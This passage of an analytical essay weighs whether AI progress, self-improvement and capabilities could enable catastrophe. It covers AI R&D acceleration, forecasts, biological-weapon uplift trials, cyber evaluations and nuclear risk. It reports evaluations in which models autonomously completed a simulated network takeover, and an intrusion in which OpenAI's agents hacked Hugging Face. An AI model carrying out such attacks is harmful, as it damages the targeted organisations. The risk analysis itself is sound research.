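*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that, as of March 2025, the computation used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Multiplied together, these gains made each year's progress equivalent to using about 13.5 times as much computation with the old algorithms. By this measure, GPT-4's training was equivalent to 100,000 to a million times as much computation as GPT-2's.

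The same paper estimates that the largest runs can grow by another factor of about 10,000 before they hit limits on power and other resources. At 4.5-fold a year, that would take just over six years, until 2031. If algorithms improve 1,000-fold in the same decade, the combined increase is ten-million-fold, or an average of about fivefold a year. So even a paper that argues for an intelligence explosion projects that these inputs will grow at less than half their recent rate. Still, ten-million-fold is at least ten times the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

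Chips may become scarce sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year, its share of those chips rises by about a third each year, which can't go on indefinitely. Longer runs would postpone the limit but not remove it. Power is partly a political problem. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

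Money could run short before either. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that investors still fund most of the spending. Budgets therefore depend on investors' expectations, and a year or two of disappointing progress could shrink them even if companies were still able to build much more. Spending that grows several-fold a year would also eventually outgrow the economy.

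### When progress feeds on itself

Limits on chips and money matter less if AI systems can find better algorithms themselves. People call this recursive self-improvement but disagree about what counts. In a July note, METR (2026) found that some writers apply the term whenever AI feeds back into AI research, others only when that feedback is strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only when the research needs no people.

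Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and study self-sustaining acceleration. This means that progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stop growing. In their model, A is algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computation for the same result. With the other inputs fixed, a simple version of the equation is:

dA/dt = k × A^E

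The left side is the pace of discovery, k stands for the fixed inputs, and E is the percentage by which the pace rises when A rises by 1%. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is k × A^(E−1). If E is 1, the growth rate is constant. If E is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. For example, when E is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%. If E is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and an E of 1.2 means that each doubling raises it by 15%.

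In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, E has been well below 1. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so steady progress has required more and more of them. AI research has a further source of feedback, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which can help find the next algorithms:

E = (effect of existing ideas on discovery) + (effect of capability on discovery) × (effect of algorithms on capability)

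The last two effects multiply, so if models become much better but contribute little to research, the loop stays weak.

To estimate its strength, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition for acceleration, E > 1, as a product of three factors that must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The second is the effect of better algorithms on capability, which is about 6.5 when they measure capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The third, the effect of capability on research, must therefore be at least 1/6.5, which means each additional index point must raise research effort by about 15%.

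The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16), which makes the product of the three factors about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, and they consider the fourfold figure too high. But they think the loop has been getting stronger, so an average since early 2025 may understate its current strength.

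Their conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, as in one estimate they list, the first factor rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is below the 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation going to its own coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

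Even above the threshold, the acceleration may be brief. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that step became free, training would be only twice as efficient as at the start, and further progress would depend entirely on the other step. Experiments may be such a bottleneck, since researchers need chips to test ideas however quickly a model produces them. Data may be another. Some algorithms also help only in larger training runs, so a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could discover them and gain little.

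None of these obstacles is certain to limit progress. METR's July note, which two of the paper's authors wrote, describes the evidence for them as less than overwhelming and does not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to narrow, easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than one across the whole economy.

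### Signs of acceleration inside the companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff began using chatbots to write short pieces of code in 2023, and that agents were editing whole files by 2025. Anthropic now publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share cannot keep rising this fast for long, because it cannot pass 100% and the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over.

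Other internal figures are easy to overinterpret. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR (2026) calculates that if researchers spent half their time on code before AI, an eightfold increase in code makes them about 2.8 times as productive (8^0.5). The multiplier falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It would be smaller still if the new code is wordier.

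Better evidence came from an outside review by METR, whose researchers Anthropic allowed to examine internal data and interview staff for about eleven weeks. METR reported on 5 November that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of that share, and it would not rule out an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

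Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, so the public cannot see part of the increase. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's judgment is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic was exaggerating its progress before listing its shares.

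The public cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. METR acknowledges that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

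In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, and the gap between twelvefold and 1.9-fold suggests why. A researcher who writes code twelve times as fast still has to wait for experiments and colleagues.

A doubled pace does not prove that the acceleration can sustain itself. Progress may speed up once, when AI takes over routine work, then stop accelerating because the remaining work still depends on people. METR found that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and does little alone. It saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress within twelve months, but its staff changed their minds several times and have little confidence in this conclusion.

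Work on NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as quickly as possible, points to a possible bottleneck in AI progress. They made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for about a 4% improvement, and started them from an already highly optimised version. AI agents have made only small contributions so far, according to The Decoder. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. More hours from the same robot soon add little, but a taller robot could reach higher apples.

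### What forecasters expect

The METR report changed several prominent forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, called the report the biggest single influence on its November update, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, now expects a superhuman AI researcher, a system that can take over AI research, in 2027 rather than around 2030.

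The boldest forecast comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to Zvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). His estimate assumes that nobody slows down, and he calls for a pause.

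| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
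| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |

The institute's panel set a demanding test, because a single occupation in which AI lags can delay the date. But Christiano describes systems much better than people at almost everything, so the definitions explain little of the gap. The panel also answered before the mathematical results and METR's report, which explains some of it. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that such AI exists before 2100. Combined with the conditional median of 2050, this implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

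Christiano argues mainly by analogy with mathematics. He told an audience in Toronto that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade, and that the same could happen in machine learning. He concedes that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but companies are also investing far more in automating it, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He accepts that the current pace cannot last indefinitely, but sees "really no evidence" of a slowdown within four years. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say much faster gains are likely within a year or two.

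The analogy is weakest where experiments are expensive. A model may have to train another model to find out whether an algorithm works at full scale. Faster progress in machine learning is plausible, but these experiments make it unlikely to match the speed of the October results.

The November forecasts are also less independent than they look, since the AI Futures team relied heavily on one report with most of its evidence removed. Zvi, who shares its alarm, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a wider range for artificial general intelligence: a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. One of its reasons for a later date is a possible shortage of computing power around 2028.

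### The sceptics and their record

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text does not teach a system how the physical world works. Even if he is right about that, premise 2 could still be true. AI systems produced October's mathematical advances without any experience of physical objects, and the feedback loop mostly requires skill at programming and running experiments on computers.

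Ramez Naam's doubts rest more directly on data. In September he asked where the intelligence explosion was, because OpenAI's results on real research tasks looked flat to him. OpenAI later reported that success on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, which suggests that progress has not been flat, though these figures are the company's own.

Recent sceptical forecasts have done badly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Even Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is known for short timelines, had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration of the kind that occurred. In August 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 at 8%, and experts put it at 20%. Nobody has shown a threefold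 acceleration yet, but it is within METR's range for Anthropic.

Some predictions of rapid progress have also been wrong. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals are still hiring them. He was extrapolating from progress at reading images, which is only part of a radiologist's job. People could be making the same mistake about AI research if writing code and running tests turn out to be the parts that were easiest to automate.

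A slower trend would not be enough to defeat premise 2, however. Even if the time horizon doubled only once a year from now on, it would reach a working month, up from 16 hours, in 2029 or 2030. Progress would have to nearly stop, and neither the slowdown Ord expects nor the limits on power and chips imply that it will within the next few years.

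## Does scientific ability make weapons easier to build?

Premise 3 of the warning is that scientific ability includes weapons-relevant ability. A continued rise in capability is dangerous only if this is true. In biology, the two abilities are hard to separate. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that people need the same information to make a bioweapon as to make a vaccine or an antidote.

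A model can be very good at biology without making an attack much more likely. How much it raises the risk depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they already had. A chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would have found provides no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

### The stages of building a weapon

A would-be attacker has to get through roughly six stages, and a model can help much more with some than with others.

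| Stage | What a model can contribute | What limits its help |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Finds, combines and explains published research | Much of it was already easy to find |
| Planning | Suggests what to do next and interprets results | It makes mistakes that a novice may not notice |
| Hands-on skill | Suggests why an experiment failed | Somebody has to do the work, and skill takes practice |
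| Materials | Explains what a project needs | Suppliers' checks, export controls and cost |
| Production | Helps to solve problems as they arise | Equipment, time and contamination |
| Use | Helps with planning | Weather, detection and the fragility of the weapon itself |

Convenience can matter even when someone is only gathering information. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, describes a "stark qualitative difference" between getting everything in one answer and trying, and probably failing, to find the pieces yourself.

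An attack requires success at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. Suppose a novice has an 80% chance of success at each of the first two stages, knowledge and planning, and a 20% chance at each of the other four. The overall chance is 0.8^2 × 0.2^4, or about 1 in 1,000. A model that guaranteed success at the first two stages would raise this by only about half, while one that doubled the chance at each of the other four would raise it 16-fold. These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument is mostly about whether AI helps with the physical work.

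Some weapons depend less than others on large-scale production and delivery. To kill many people with a chemical weapon, an attacker has to make and spread a large amount of it. In 1995 a Japanese cult released nerve gas on three Tokyo train lines at rush hour and killed 13 people, far short of a catastrophe. A contagious disease multiplies and spreads on its own, so an attacker has less need to produce and deliver it in large amounts. This is the main reason the debate focuses mostly on biology.

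### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence about hands-on work comes from a randomised trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly given access to the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the internet, and the other 76 had the internet alone. The models ran without the developers' filters for dangerous requests.

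Participants knew the goal, but they had to work out a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
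| Estimated effect on a typical task | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The group with models did slightly worse at completing all three core tasks, the outcome that Hong and colleagues had registered in advance. But people who used models finished the easiest core task about six days sooner, and the group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

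The 1.4-fold estimate in the last row comes from a statistical model that combines results from all five tasks to predict the effect on a similar task. Under this model, there is about an 86% chance that AI helps at all. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. For the three core tasks together, the same model estimates a 1.32-fold increase, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

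Only nine people completed the core tasks, and Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can change the result. If three more people with models had succeeded, the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79. The interval for the core tasks ranges from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models multiplying it by about 2.6, from 6.6% to about 17%. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of 2025 did not make novices five or ten times as likely to succeed, but it can't rule out a doubling. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

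The result surprised most of the experts. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models (about 21 people) and 12% of people without would complete the core tasks. Only four people with models did. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work is for a novice, but they may have been right about how much AI helps, because they expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. That was reasonable, because a small chance of success is still small after it doubles.

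The study's conditions were easier than those of a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with materials already in stock, and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions. Of those with access to models, 40% never uploaded an image, although a picture might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

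The trial also used old models. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and by spring 2026 the best model's time horizon was more than four times as long as GPT-5's. The trial is a useful baseline but a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

### Why test scores run ahead of laboratory work

The models in the trial had looked much more capable on tests. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has 322 questions about why experiments fail and how to fix them. About three dozen leading experts each answered part of the test and scored 22% on average. The latest models score between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Even OpenAI's o3, which participants in the trial could use, beat 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties, as METR notes.

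Novices also do better on written tests with a model's help. Zhang and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy across several biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. Their headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, while the share of correct answers rose about 3.4-fold. On the virology test, the average score rose from 5% to 28%. The exception was a test with long written answers, where novices scored 53% with models and 58% without.

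Answering an expert's question is easier than doing an expert's work, partly because whoever wrote the question has already decided which facts matter. A novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge the model's reply. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, says the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might catch an error that could set a novice back a week. This may be why participants who used the models more did no better. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows techniques that are hard to describe.

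Planning a series of experiments also takes judgement that separate questions do not measure. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked for the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. Both are far newer than any model in the novice trial. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. They often chose correctly after a one-sentence hint, so they seem to have had the knowledge but not used it. *LabBench* may understate their judgement, because its criteria follow what the laboratory decided, and a different choice may have been just as good.

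### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what practitioners know but cannot fully put into words. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision. A student can need more than 50 attempts even to move a small amount of liquid accurately. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier to building a biological weapon, better instructions won't help much.

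Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, defends this view with the history of the Soviet weapons programme. Scientists at one institute designed a weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The staff there took five years to produce it. They needed the designers to work beside them, and then had to adapt the process to local conditions. She argues that some of the necessary knowledge is spread across a team, and that secrecy makes it harder for a team to learn.

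The factory's staff were professionals with better documents than a terrorist is likely to have, so the case is strong evidence that instructions alone are not enough. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a model, unlike a document, can answer follow-up questions. The Belfer Center at Harvard thinks models can partly replace knowledge that once took decades of experience. The factory also had to produce on an industrial scale, which an attacker with a contagious disease might not need.

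RAND, an American research institute, has published assessments that seem to conflict. In January 2024, RAND (2024) asked teams to plan a biological attack, some with AI models and some with only the internet, and concluded that the models did not substantially raise the risk. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the study had too many limitations to settle the matter. Nearly two years later, in RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They also asked three models from 2024 about producing a virus and report that the guidance was accurate. By August 2026, RAND was calling AI-enabled bioweapons a potentially catastrophic but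 manageable risk and proposing nine ways to reduce it, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

This is less of a reversal than it appears, because the studies measured different things. The 2024 study compared the quality of plans made with and without a model. Brent and McKelvey asked whether the models' instructions were correct. They had no comparison group and did not have novices carry out the instructions. As experts, they also knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer. The later trial gave novices stronger models than the three Brent and McKelvey tested, and nearly all the novices still failed to complete the core tasks. Accurate answers to an expert's questions are therefore weak evidence that a novice could succeed.

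The best evidence on why the novices failed comes from their conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examines these records, concentrating on one core task in which participants had to make two choices at a computer before starting the physical work. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to succeed, which made the physical work look like the main obstacle.

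But many of the 56 had asked for several options, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made both choices correctly in their last attempt, so the success rate in the physical work was 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory.

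So bad advice caused some of the failures that seemed to show the importance of tacit knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions, and they expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. SecureBio, which carried out the analysis with RAND, exists to reduce biological risks and may be inclined to expect the worst, but the notebook counts do not depend on its opinion. The same figures also strongly support the view that tacit knowledge matters, since 17 of the 29 people who started the physical work with the right plan still failed. The trial ended well before the stages that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers hardest, such as scaling up and turning a biological agent into a weapon.

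### What the developers say about their own models

AI companies test new models against danger thresholds that they set themselves. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. It had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, and chose the rating as a precaution. Anthropic and Google strengthened their protections that year because they too could no longer rule out that their models would give such help to people with little scientific background.

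Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk into two levels. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, Anthropic also placed a successor, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

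These judgements are compatible with the trial, which tested much older models on novices. A well-resourced group has laboratories and trained staff, so it can spot bad advice and act on good advice. Nobody has measured uplift for such groups in a comparable trial. METR explains that such a trial would be hard to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success in new research is difficult to define, and the research itself could be dangerous.

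Outside checks cover only part of what the companies claim. The METR testing cited in the summary of Anthropic's June report covered AI research, not biology. On biology, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write relevant laboratory protocols. This supports the claim that models have dangerous knowledge, but doesn't show how far Mythos 5 would advance a well-resourced group. In each case, the company decided whether its own model had crossed a threshold. Its incentives are mixed, since a high rating makes a model look more impressive but harder to release.

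Some independent scientists think the danger from chatbots is still small. Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, co-wrote a review that found research on AI and biological risk immature and often speculative, and found no immediate risk from the models of the time. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of models such as Claude on present risk relatively limited, according to a Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis (enikos.gr, 2026). He thinks models built specifically for biological research could change this.

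### Models trained on biology

A biological design model is trained on genetic sequences or molecular structures instead of ordinary text, and generates new ones. In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, announced that such models had helped to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. A guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, said that the most unusual design differed by about 7% from anything known in nature, and that some outperformed the best natural viruses of their kind. The viruses do not infect people, but the result shows that a model can contribute something not already in the scientific literature. This weakens the argument that AI only makes public information easier to find.

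Design models mainly help at the planning stage, and they might help experts more than novices, because they are difficult to use and someone still has to make and test what they propose. Chatbots could make them easier to use. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents and found that they could begin to operate specialised tools. Whether the agents can also produce good designs with these tools needs further testing. Design models can be fairly small, so their danger does not depend on the enormous computing power used for general-purpose models.

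An attacker who has a design must still complete the physical stages, where outsiders such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA have a chance to intervene. These stages would also hinder an AI system acting on its own, since it would need people or automated laboratories to do the work. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that by October 2026 there was no public evidence that an AI agent had independently started a bioweapons project.

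### Cyberattacks need no laboratory

In computer security, the model can do the work itself. An attacker needs no laboratory and can try again within seconds if a program fails. This makes cyberattacks much more like mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest.

AISI built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On separate expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

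If the 32 steps were equally difficult, finishing 3 attempts in 10 would require about 96% reliability at each step. AISI later reported that a newer version of the same model finished 6 of 10, equivalent to about 98% per step, and also solved a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to solve. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the newer version is better at the first simulation, but its success on the second makes a real improvement more likely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, so the ability was not unique to one company.

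Real networks can be harder to attack than the one in AISI's test. AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm, so it could keep trying after a failure. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.7^10), but a real company might notice the first failure and block the rest. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

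OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. The rating was again a company's judgement of its own product. But there is much stronger independent evidence that AI can break into computers than there is for any claim about biological uplift. It comes from AISI's tests and from real intrusions in 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

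OpenAI's ratings compare models within a field, so "Critical" in cyber and "High" in biology do not mean that a cyberattack would kill more people than a biological attack. The strongest evidence for Premise 3 comes from cybersecurity, where the victim of a successful attack often loses money and data but there are no deaths.

### Why nuclear weapons are the weakest case

The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades. The difficulty of getting suitable nuclear material stops most governments and every terrorist group from building a bomb. Producing the material takes large, expensive industrial facilities that are hard to hide, and those who have it guard it closely. A model may explain the physics better than a textbook, but it can't supply the material.

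In the six-stage calculation, a group with no chance of getting the material has no chance of building the weapon, even if an AI model guarantees success at every other stage. A government that already has the material could benefit from help with design or engineering, but it can usually hire its own specialists, so AI would probably save it time rather than let it build a weapon it otherwise couldn't.

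In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that analysts often think about biological weapons as they do about nuclear ones. Because biological equipment has many legitimate uses and is sold commercially, they conclude that the weapons must be easy to build. She replies that in biology the barrier is expertise. If she is right, bioweapons are harder to build than many people assume, but AI might lower the main barrier to building them. The main barrier to a nuclear programme is physical, so AI is more likely to increase the nuclear danger through the computers and people that control existing weapons than by helping anyone build new ones.

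## How could these capabilities lead to catastrophe?

A model that can help someone build a weapon or break into a network can cause harm only if someone uses that ability or the model acts on its own. Defences may still stop the attack or limit the damage, but premise 4 of the warning is that they won't.

### More power in more hands

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one mainly through luck.

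Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems together. People also have very different motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

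Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never use one, but hundreds might, and each bomb could destroy a city. A weapon that is harder to make can be just as dangerous if one use does enough damage. Suppose making a weapon takes five semi-skilled people a year. Most cities might survive if each successful group built one small bomb, but civilisation might not last long if each released a disease that could kill billions.

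Some black-ball technologies could cause catastrophe even if nobody had unusual motives. A technology that made nuclear submarines easy to track, for example, would tempt an ordinary government to strike first. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident his hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) predicts that people will eventually discover "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group with a typical education do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he expects superintelligence to lead to their discovery much sooner. He adds that a system that follows orders could be as dangerous as one that doesn't, because the danger depends mostly on how much power the system gives to whoever directs it.

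Nielsen admits that he relies partly on intuition, which physicists and chemists tend to share and economists tend not to. He also points out that if a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it does not take superhuman intelligence, so the risks that would depend most on superintelligence are the hardest to demonstrate. Whether a recipe for catastrophe would work depends on the defences against it, since a disease that devastates one population may do little to another that is already immune.

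### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose N people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a chance p of attempting it and succeeding in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so:

P(at least one catastrophe in a year) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, the results are:

| People able to do it | Chance within a year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
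| 180,000 | 16.5% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos used this formula to estimate how long a civilisation survives once biotechnology spreads. The number of people in the middle row is close to his count of those who wrote at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that with that many people, civilisation has an even chance of ending within 3.8 years. If an attack also needed a large budget that only 2,755 actors had, that period would be 251 years.

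The formula is sound, but nobody has measured N or p. Sotos defines N as the number of people who can do everything from making the weapon to delivering it, but he counts people who have written genetics papers, which does not show that they could do the rest. The trial in which nearly all the novices failed, even with AI models, also suggests that the true number is far below a million. With 180,000 capable people and a p of one in a million, the chance of getting through a decade safely would be 17%, yet no deliberate biological catastrophe has happened since Sotos's data ended in 2015. This counts against his inputs for existing technology, though he had a future technique in mind.

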